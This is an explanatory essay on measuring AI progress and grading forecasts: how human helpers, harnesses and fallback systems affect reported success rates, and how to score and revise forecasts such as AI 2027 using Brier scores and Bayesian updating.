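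## Finding how much scripts, harnesses and people contribute

Repeated runs and attacks reveal only the failures that reach the final result, and many don't because a hand-written rule, a second model or a person corrects them first. A company that reports 95% success may be including tasks that succeeded only with this help. That is fair if the forecast was about the whole deployed system. But if the forecast was that AI would work without people, or that one learned model could handle nearly anything, testers need to know who or what did each part of the work.

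### How to separate the parts

The procedure has four steps:

1. List everything that isn't the learned model, including hand-written rules, other models, the harness, and the people who answer questions, approve actions or take over.
2. Record each time one of these parts takes over, what triggered it and how long it lasted.
3. Remove one part, or replace it with something simpler, and run the same tasks again. Then remove several parts together, because two of them may cover for each other.
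4. Compare the success rates, the costs and the severity of the failures.

The unaided success rate is the share of all tasks that the system completes correctly without help. Forecasters have to say in advance what counts as help. In a forecast about jobs, assistance from people counts as help, but the harness usually doesn't.

Suppose an insurance company gives an agent 1,000 claims, with staff available when it asks for them (the figures are invented):

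| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 700 | 20 | 720 |
| Agent with help from staff | 250 | 30 | 280 |
| All claims | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The overall success rate is 95%, but the unaided rate is only 70%. The company could also truthfully advertise 97%, because the agent got 700 of its 720 solo claims right. The 97% figure leaves out every claim on which the agent needed help.

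The agent may have asked for help it didn't need. If the staff stop answering and it gets 100 of the 280 remaining claims right, it succeeds on 80% of all claims. Apart from random variation between runs, its success rate without the staff could be anywhere from 70% to 98%, and the company would have to try removing them to find out.

For a forecast about employment, how much time people spend helping matters more than how often they help. If a claim takes a person an hour and staff help with 280 of 1,000 claims for six minutes each, they spend 28 hours on work that used to take 1,000. If they have to redo those 280 claims from the beginning, they spend 280 hours.

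Measuring autonomy by steps instead of tasks can also mislead. An agent that needs help with 2% of its steps is "98% autonomous", but if each task has 20 steps and the requests for help are independent, it completes only 67% of tasks without asking.

A company can also raise the unaided rate by making the agent ask for help less often. Suppose it asks about 150 claims instead of 280, and 135 of those are right. It handles the other 850 alone and gets 775 right. The unaided rate rises from 70% to 77.5%, but overall success falls to 91%, and the agent gets 9% of the claims it handles alone wrong instead of 3%. Because the unaided rate can rise while overall success falls, testers should always report both.

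### Why a system has a fallback

Sceptics tend to treat every takeover as the limit of what the model can do. Sometimes it is. But a company may also have used simple rules because they were cheaper than training, or kept a person involved for safety or legal reasons. These explanations predict different results:

| Reason for the fallback | If the model has to do the work itself | As models improve |
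|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the work reliably | It fails at many of the tasks it used to hand over | Takeovers become rarer on the same tasks |
| Rules were cheaper than training | It may fail at first, but does well once the company trains it for that part | Takeovers stay level until someone does the engineering |
| Safety or the law requires it | It often succeeds | Takeovers stay level or even increase until someone changes the policy |

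A company can have more than one of these reasons for using a fallback, and would usually rather call it a precaution than a weakness. So the results of a removal test should carry more weight than the company's explanation.

### The hand-written rules in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and beat the reigning world champions in 2019. An appendix to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the actions that hand-written rules still controlled when the system became superhuman. The rules bought items, replaced used supplies, chose which items to keep ready for use, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the players.

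The team gave engineering reasons for leaving some actions to rules. Handing an action to the learned system raised the level the system could reach, but took work to set up and might have disrupted its learning. The team calls the rules "rudimentary", so they were probably worse than a good player's judgement and held the system back somewhat.

Testers could train a second version of OpenAI Five that makes its own purchases and see how well it plays. This would be fairer than switching the purchasing rules off, since a team that never buys anything would lose to almost anyone. Testers could also give the same rules to a much weaker program. If that program still lost badly to professionals, the rules alone could not explain OpenAI Five's victories.

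A forecast that AI would beat the best Dota players therefore came true under the rules of those matches, but a forecast that one system would learn every part of the game did not. Someone who knew only who won could not have told that the second forecast had failed.

### Two harnesses, one model

Unlike hand-written rules, a harness doesn't usually take decisions away from the model, but it can affect the result just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for one model with two harnesses on the same private set of games, at six levels of reasoning effort:

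| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can keep using it. The best-known pair of scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes from different effort levels. The harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort.

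The Provider Adapter supplies no solutions to the games. It lets the model reuse its own earlier work, so the gap between the harnesses mostly measures how much worse the model does when it forgets that work. In the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

OpenAI had run a similar test on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and enabled compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the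 average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so readers can't tell how much each one helped, though testing them separately would have taken just two more sets of runs.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the private games with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and a better harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter added the other 37. This split depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first, because a better harness doesn't help every model equally. On the public games, for example, OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score by only 25 points.

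TNW's headline is therefore only partly right. The harness clearly matters a great deal, because Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. But the harness alone can't explain a score near 100%, because Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's own test and still scored only 38.3%, on games that anyone can play and study.

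This kind of swap also checks for hidden human knowledge. If a weak model scores almost as well as a strong one with the same harness, the harness probably contains much of the solution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and if the test used the public games, the developers could have adjusted the harness until every game worked. To make the claim convincing, someone else would have to run the unchanged harness on games the developers had never seen.

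Which score to use depends on the forecast. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter score is more relevant to forecasts about deployed systems, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products. The adapter is also closer to the conditions for human players, who could remember their earlier thinking. ARC Prize tried a third harness that let Astra write and run its own code. Astra built map readers and search programs for individual games, but the human players had no such tools, so those results are less suitable for comparison with people.

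### What "with fallback" means for Claude

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combined index of benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback". "Max" is the model's highest effort setting. The evidence suggests that "with fallback" reflects a restriction on what Opus 5.5 may answer, rather than help from another model on questions it finds too hard.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automatic safety checks, called classifiers, examine every request. If they flag risky cybersecurity work, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Flagged requests in biology, or in a small part of building leading language models, go to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a refusal by a classifier triggers the switch. If the model is overloaded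 or the server fails, the user gets an error message.

Artificial Analysis (2026) used the same mechanism to test a related model, Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answered the flagged requests and produced about 4% of the output tokens. The label on Opus 5.5 almost certainly means the same thing.

Anthropic sends flagged questions to a weaker model, which also shows that the takeovers are a restriction. If they were meant to cover for missing ability, hard questions would go to a stronger model. Takeovers have also expanded as ability increased. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, and Anthropic says it added the biology fallback to Opus 5.5 because the newer model is more capable. Counting each takeover as a failure would therefore make Opus 5.5 look worse at biology than Opus 5.

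Safety isn't the only reason. Anthropic says the category for language-model development covers requests that could help build competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. A public test that includes language-model development could therefore make Opus 5.5 look less useful for that work than it is inside Anthropic, which matters for forecasts of automated AI research.

A test on Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with similar checks, shows how much the scoring rule can affect results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI. One included the answers from Opus 4.8, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The second rule lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, but lowered the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

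The science result looks much like the invented insurance example, but Fable 5's low unaided score comes from refusals and isn't evidence of poor science. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for the 37.6-point difference between the two scores, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It therefore answered at most 62.4% of them, and its score of 55.56% means it got at least 89% of those right.

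The refused questions might still be harder than the rest. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. Some of that difference may come from the tasks rather than the models. The best test would be to give the flagged tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer guardrails. Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the public, so independent testers couldn't do this.

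These takeovers are easy to miscount. After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. The main model doesn't refuse those requests, so a tester who counts refusals will miss them. Recording which model produced each answer is better, and Inspect, a testing tool described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, does this. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of tasks. The 4% figure for Fable 5.1 is a share of output tokens, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 needed half as many takeovers.

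### How often people help Waymo's cars

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, but its cars can request advice from remote staff. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* quotes the company's explanation that the driving software contacts staff when it meets an ambiguous situation, rather than staff watching the cars for trouble. The software can reject their suggestion. In an example from the newsletter Changing Lanes, a car can't determine which lane is open. An employee checks the car's data and replies that the left lane is clear, and the car checks this against its own sensors before moving. The newsletter describes the job as closer to air traffic control than to remote driving.

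Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best public figures on staffing. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo reveals key stat* called 70 surprisingly few, with big implications for whether Waymo can make money.

There is one assistant for about 43 cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride even if they are never idle. A taxi driver is needed for the whole ride and the time between rides. The remaining human labour is therefore small, though this figure leaves out cleaners, mechanics and other staff.

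But we can't tell from staffing how many rides need help. Suppose the assistants are busy half the time. They would then answer about 1.8 requests per ride if each took 30 seconds, or about 0.18 if each took five minutes. If requests fall randomly across rides, 17% of rides would get no help in the first case and 84% in the second, and both cases fit the published numbers.

In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote operators, and Hawkins (2026) reports that they refused to disclose how often staff have to intervene. He also reports that only Tesla says it lets remote operators control the vehicle. Counting a minute of remote driving and a minute of advice as the same kind of help would therefore make Tesla's and Waymo's systems look more alike than they are.

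Some of Waymo's requests seem to come from caution. In a filing about a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo told California regulators that its cars can treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, but may still request an employee's confirmation that it is safe to go. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Such an event comes close to an accidental removal test, because many cars may request advice at once and the same staff can't answer them all immediately. It also shows that requests that are rare on average can all arrive in the same hour, a weakness that would not appear in an ordinary week.

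To test how much its cars depend on staff advice without the danger of removing the staff, Waymo could have each car record its own plan before the advice arrives, then compare the two. If the plan was safe and matched the advice 99% of the time, most requests for advice would be precautions. If the plan was often wrong, the requests would reflect a real limit in what the car can do. Waymo would also have to examine the disagreements, because its cars sometimes reject advice and may be right to do so.

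The trend in requests per 1,000 miles would be informative too, but only for the same streets and conditions. If requests per mile halve in San Francisco while Waymo expands into snowy cities where requests are more frequent, the rate for the whole fleet might not change. Some human work will probably continue however well the cars drive. Waymo has a separate team that coordinates with emergency services and follows up after collisions, and the law may require a person to do that work.

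### Humanoid robots with a remote operator

A remote operator can also do the whole job. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot during every chore she saw. 1X planned to let owners book such an operator for chores the robot couldn't do on its own, and to train the robot on the recordings.

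An operator controlled the robot during those chores, so its unaided success rate was zero, however many went well. The demonstration was still good evidence about the robot's body. If a person can load a dishwasher using the robot's arms and cameras, they are good enough for the task, and a later failure without the operator would probably be due to the software. A video of a remotely operated robot is almost useless for forecasting AI unless the company says who was in control.

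The most natural explanation is that the robot lacks the ability, since 1X offered the operators for chores it couldn't do by itself. If so, the share of operator time should fall quickly as recordings accumulate. A company could hide a lack of progress by dropping the hardest chores from its service, so testers should track the robot's performance on a fixed list of chores, in homes it has never visited and with the operator disconnected.

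In November 2026, Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics-Sim, a simulated test of this kind in which language models control a virtual humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then tries the task in ten new scenes, where the room, the lighting and details of the task have changed. No person moves the arms, so the score measures the model and its own code, though a simulation can't show how a robot would cope with a wet plate or a loose rug.

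## Scoring a forecast and revising it

Even with good measurements, the scoring method can change how well a forecaster appears to have done. A claim with a deadline can be scored as right or wrong. Probabilities need a rule that penalises confident mistakes more than cautious ones. A long scenario such as *AI 2027* needs a different approach, because hardly any of its details will come true on the exact date.

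### Right or wrong by a date

A yes-or-no score suits Greenblatt's version of Anthropic's prediction because, at the start of July 2027, AI either will or won't be able to do the three kinds of work he listed. But such a score counts a miss of one month the same as a miss of 30 years and gives forecasters no credit for admitting they were unsure.

The dates that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave for an Automated Coder in August 2026 show how much one date leaves out:

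| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Suppose the milestone arrives in January 2029. Halstead's median would be exactly right, Kokotajlo's 14 months too early, and Lifland's a year too late. But the date would fall well inside all three ranges, so the result would be weak evidence that Halstead is the best forecaster.

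### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the usual way to grade probabilities. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Here is an invented example:

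| Event | Probability | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a coding exam | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| An agent runs a small shop for a month | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A robot cooks dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.14, and nearly all of it comes from the shop.

Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score for a forecast of *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects a score of 0.16 for forecasting 20% and about 0.18 for forecasting 5%.

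The Brier score works badly for rare but very important events. In January 2026 Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. If that doesn't happen, she scores 0.01 and a sceptic who said 0% scores 0. The scores barely differ, although a 10% chance would justify far more preparation than no chance.

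### Scoring a scenario by its pace

The AI Futures Project uses a "pace of progress" multiplier for *AI 2027*. The forecasters write a detailed scenario and later check whether events are roughly following it. If so, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and adjust the remaining dates. A multiplier of 0.5 means events are taking twice as long as predicted.

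OpenAI's market value is a simple case. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June. The rise took about six months instead of two to three, so real progress was roughly 40% as fast as the scenario predicted. The project's own figure was 44%, according to Lifland's comments on Second Thoughts.

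To turn a pace into a new date, the forecasters divide the time from the scenario's start by the pace:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25)/pace

The scenario starts at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it places at the start of 2027 would happen around the end of July 2027.

The formula assumes that one number can describe the rest of the story. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is really two stories: ordinary progress until early 2027, then a huge jump as AI takes over most office work. Being right about the ordinary part is little evidence that the jump will follow. The forecasters partly agree, since they doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the jump would begin in 2027.

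### How *AI 2027* has done

The AI Futures Project published the first grading, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in February. The forecasters concluded that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on how they average the results. The last column below applies the formula to an Automated Coder at the start of 2027.

| How the forecasters average | Pace | New date |
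|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 |
| By category, highest result | 66% | November 2027 |
| Mean of all 15 predictions | 75% | July 2027 |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

The choice of average alone moves the date by 11 months. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so averaging over predictions gives that one subject almost half the weight. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have averaged only about 58%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because its forecasters are much less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have. That reason is sensible, and averaging by category made their scenario look worse, but they should choose the average before they see the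 results.

Individual items differed even more. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The leading company's annualized revenue reached $18 billion by the end of the year in the scenario, and OpenAI's actually reached about $20 billion.

The coding result may look worse than it should. Because of the faulty tests that OpenAI found, a model might have needed to remember some of the answers to reach 85%. But Epoch AI found that models had collectively solved 87% of the problems, and it doubted that errors alone had held scores near 80% at the end of 2025.

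Revenue shows that customers will pay, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Kokotajlo argued on Second Thoughts that revenue is closely related to what AI can do in the real world. The blog's writer replied that revenue was remarkably high for such a young technology and remarkably low for models as capable as the benchmarks implied. Both can be true, so a forecast that gets revenue right may still be wrong about why it grew.

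The score for METR's time horizon depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was at 66% of the pace of the curve the forecasters published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace of a central curve from their model. Readers could see only the published curve, so 66% is the fairer score for the forecast, though 104% is a better measure of the model behind it.

A time horizon forecast that scores well now can also soon score badly. The central curve reaches three working weeks, or about 120 hours, at 80% success by the end of 2026, about 14 times Naam's benchmark estimate for OpenAI's agents.

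The lowest grade was 17%, for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The grade measures the pace of change from the forecast's starting point, not the share of the predicted help that AI gave. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Their original estimate of the level was therefore wrong, but they may have been right about the growth. To use invented numbers, if they had expected the speed-up to go from 1.3 to 1.6 times, and later decided that it had really gone from 1.05 to 1.35, it would have risen by the full 0.3 they expected. But measured from the original starting point of 1.3, it would have risen by only 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted rise.

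The forecasters also graded the scenario's descriptions and judged most of them on schedule. As predicted, AI agents were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable, and the ones that act as personal assistants struggled to attract users. The front-runner's lead was smaller than predicted, at zero to two months instead of three to nine. The forecasters admitted that some of the correct descriptions were already true when the scenario came out. Those descriptions should earn no credit, and an outside grader might have been stricter about the vague ones.

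When the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026, it put the pace at 70% to 90% and used about 75%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the forecasters had changed the list of predictions. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had scored poorly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on schedule. They also began estimating the effects of public and internal AI systems separately. To show whether progress had sped up, they would have had to grade the same items by the same rule both times.

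Their biggest miss in August was how much the public cares about AI. They suspected that they had picked the wrong survey question, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. They may be right, but people rarely look for a better question when the original one supports their forecast. They also missed on China. The scenario described the government merging the country's AI projects, and they saw no sign that this had happened. They were closer on how far Chinese models would lag, predicting about six months when the measured gap was about seven.

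### Other track records

*AI 2027* is a single scenario, and its early predictions are closely related, so longer and broader records help show what forecasters usually get wrong. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI analysed 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The last column is calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

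| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as share of forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
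| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The group was too optimistic about SWE-bench but about right or too cautious on the other four benchmarks. The full set of results doesn't support the conclusion that believers in fast AI overestimate benchmark progress, although SWE-bench alone would have suggested it. Two of the starting scores had also just jumped because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. FrontierMath went from 2% to 24%, which made the year's result much easier to guess for people who answered late.

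The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, in which OpenAI's share dated from August. The total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even someone who used the correct figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill.

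Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think the scores matter less. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore does little to show whose long-range forecast to trust.

Cotra came third in the survey. When she reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too cautious about revenue, which she had put at $17 billion. She noted that people usually expect forecasters to err the other way. A forecaster can therefore rank near the top overall while missing badly on the question closest to economic impact.

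For 2026 she chose ten tasks, giving about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about 20% for each of the five harder ones. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) she checked them in mid-August with help from two AI models:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not yet |
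| Logistics | Organise a child's party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a film good enough for a festival: not yet |
| Designing games | Make a basic visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent text game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

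If all five easier tasks succeed by December and the mathematics paper is the only harder one that does, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.10. If the party and the short film fail, it will be 0.22. The outcome of the mathematics paper changes the score by 0.06. AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Cotra thinks AI has met her prediction "in spirit" because she was mostly thinking about the mathematics. A stricter judge would say that she specified a publishable paper.

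She estimates that AI is reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected in January. This is consistent with the finding that *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, because the two results compare reality with different forecasts. She did not raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes by a matching amount, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI as well.

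The longest record comes from 2016, when the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks. A review in February 2023 judged that AI had managed ten of them, while the experts' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 if they had predicted that every task was 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if they had predicted that every task was 1.5 times closer. So they don't seem to have been consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

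The experts' advantage over a constant 50% forecast is small, though, and changing a single judgement could remove most of it. The review counted "write a high-school essay that would get high marks" as not yet done. Within weeks of the review, a new chatbot appeared to do it, and counting that as a success would have raised the experts' score to 0.24. Other tasks remained undone for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The experts had given a 90% chance that AI would be able to beat people at Angry Birds within six years, but no leading lab seems to have seriously tried. The forecasts in the next survey, in 2022, look worse, because respondents still expected several tasks to be years away when the review judged that AI had already done them.

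### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts came from a mathematical model that the forecasters run many times with different assumptions. In August, they were encouraged that three ways of setting up the model gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. One of the three extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, thought the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

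METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. On 10 November they announced that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

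They reached the new date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
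| Extend self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing. When forecasters discard more than 96% of a model's runs, the few that remain have unusual settings. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September 2026. The AI Futures Project reports that, in one research group's early results, Claude Opus 5 appears to match experts on research-taste questions with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so AI probably hasn't reached that level on open-ended research. The forecasters also got a later date when they kept only runs in which the acceleration had been 1.2 in May.

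Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly because the subject was urgent. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The right correction depends on that reason. Many of the model's later dates should move if it underestimated how much coding help speeds up research, but they should move much less if Anthropic found a few good training methods at the right moment.

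Lifland and colleagues also calculate that the acceleration puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Progress in November 2026 would match the scenario's April 2027, which is about 126% of the scenario's pace. In February, AI's contribution to research had been the item furthest behind schedule. Some of that change may be real, but such a large swing in nine months also suggests that nobody could measure this item well enough to grade it. The five-month lead also depends on how much of all progress computing power is assumed to account for normally. If it accounts for half, an acceleration of 1.7 is only about on schedule.

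### Is one report enough?

The strongest reason for caution is METR's own warning that the redactions force the public to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. A revision of several years therefore depends heavily on a small team's judgement about one company.

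The forecasters' model also put the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more at under 4%, but METR's range for the total acceleration began at 1.3. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.24, within the range Greenblatt had expected for the year. Naam's evidence from inside OpenAI and Google, where agents finish much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, also points towards a smaller revision.

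Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but he also thinks much of the change in forecasts was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks earlier, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, forecasters should have moved their dates in several steps, and METR's report should have prompted only a fairly small one.

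Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how large the step should be. It multiplies the odds a person gave before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The following numbers are invented. Someone gives a 20% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If one is coming, they think there is a 30% chance that AI would have sped up progress this much by now. If not, they think the chance is 4%. Taking METR's estimate as exact, the new probability is:

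(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.06/0.092 ≈ 65%

But this person hasn't seen the acceleration. They have seen METR's report of one, which could be wrong because of a slow starting period, a catch-up effect or an unrepresentative index. So they should ask how likely METR was to publish such a report in each case. Suppose they settle on 40% if the researcher is coming and 15% if it isn't:

(0.2 × 0.4)/(0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.08/0.2 = 40%

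These likelihoods are close to what they would be if METR always detected a real acceleration but also reported an acceleration in a ninth of the cases where there was none. This fairly modest rate of false alarms cuts the likelihood ratio from 7.5 to 2.7 because a real acceleration was so improbable in the slower world.

The starting probability matters just as much:

| Probability before the report | If METR's estimate is exact | If it could be wrong |
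|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 12% |
| 20% | 65% | 40% |
| 50% | 88% | 73% |

Two people can therefore interpret the report the same way and still disagree about 2027. Forecasters who publish a revision should give their earlier probability and both likelihoods, so readers can see whether a disagreement comes from how forecasters interpret METR's evidence or from their earlier probabilities.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already raised their estimate because of Anthropic's own figures should move less after METR's report, since both draw on the scores of Anthropic's models. The analysis Anthropic plans to publish will also overlap with METR's report.

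Outside tests of the newest models on unfamiliar tasks would be more independent. Suppose faster progress on those tests is three times as likely if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027 as if one isn't. The person at 40% should then go up to 67% if the tests show faster progress. If the tests show the old rate of progress instead, and that result is three times as likely if one isn't coming in 2027, the person should go down to 18%, slightly below where they started.

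## What a present success or failure can prove

In public debate, people seldom work out how much one result should change the probability of a forecast. They argue that a forecast of much more capable AI is wrong because AI still fails at some task, or right because scores are rising fast. Either argument can be sound, but people usually leave out a premise, which tends to be the one they disagree about.

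### "AI still can't do this, so the forecast is wrong"

This argument works if the forecast had a date and the date has passed:

1. The forecast was that AI would be able to do X by now.
2. AI can't do X.
3. So the forecast was wrong.

People often use the same failure against a forecast with a later date:

1. The forecast is that AI will be able to do X by 2030.
2. AI can't do X now.
3. So the forecast is wrong.

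Here the conclusion doesn't follow. It needs another premise, such as "whatever stops AI from doing X now will still stop it in 2030".

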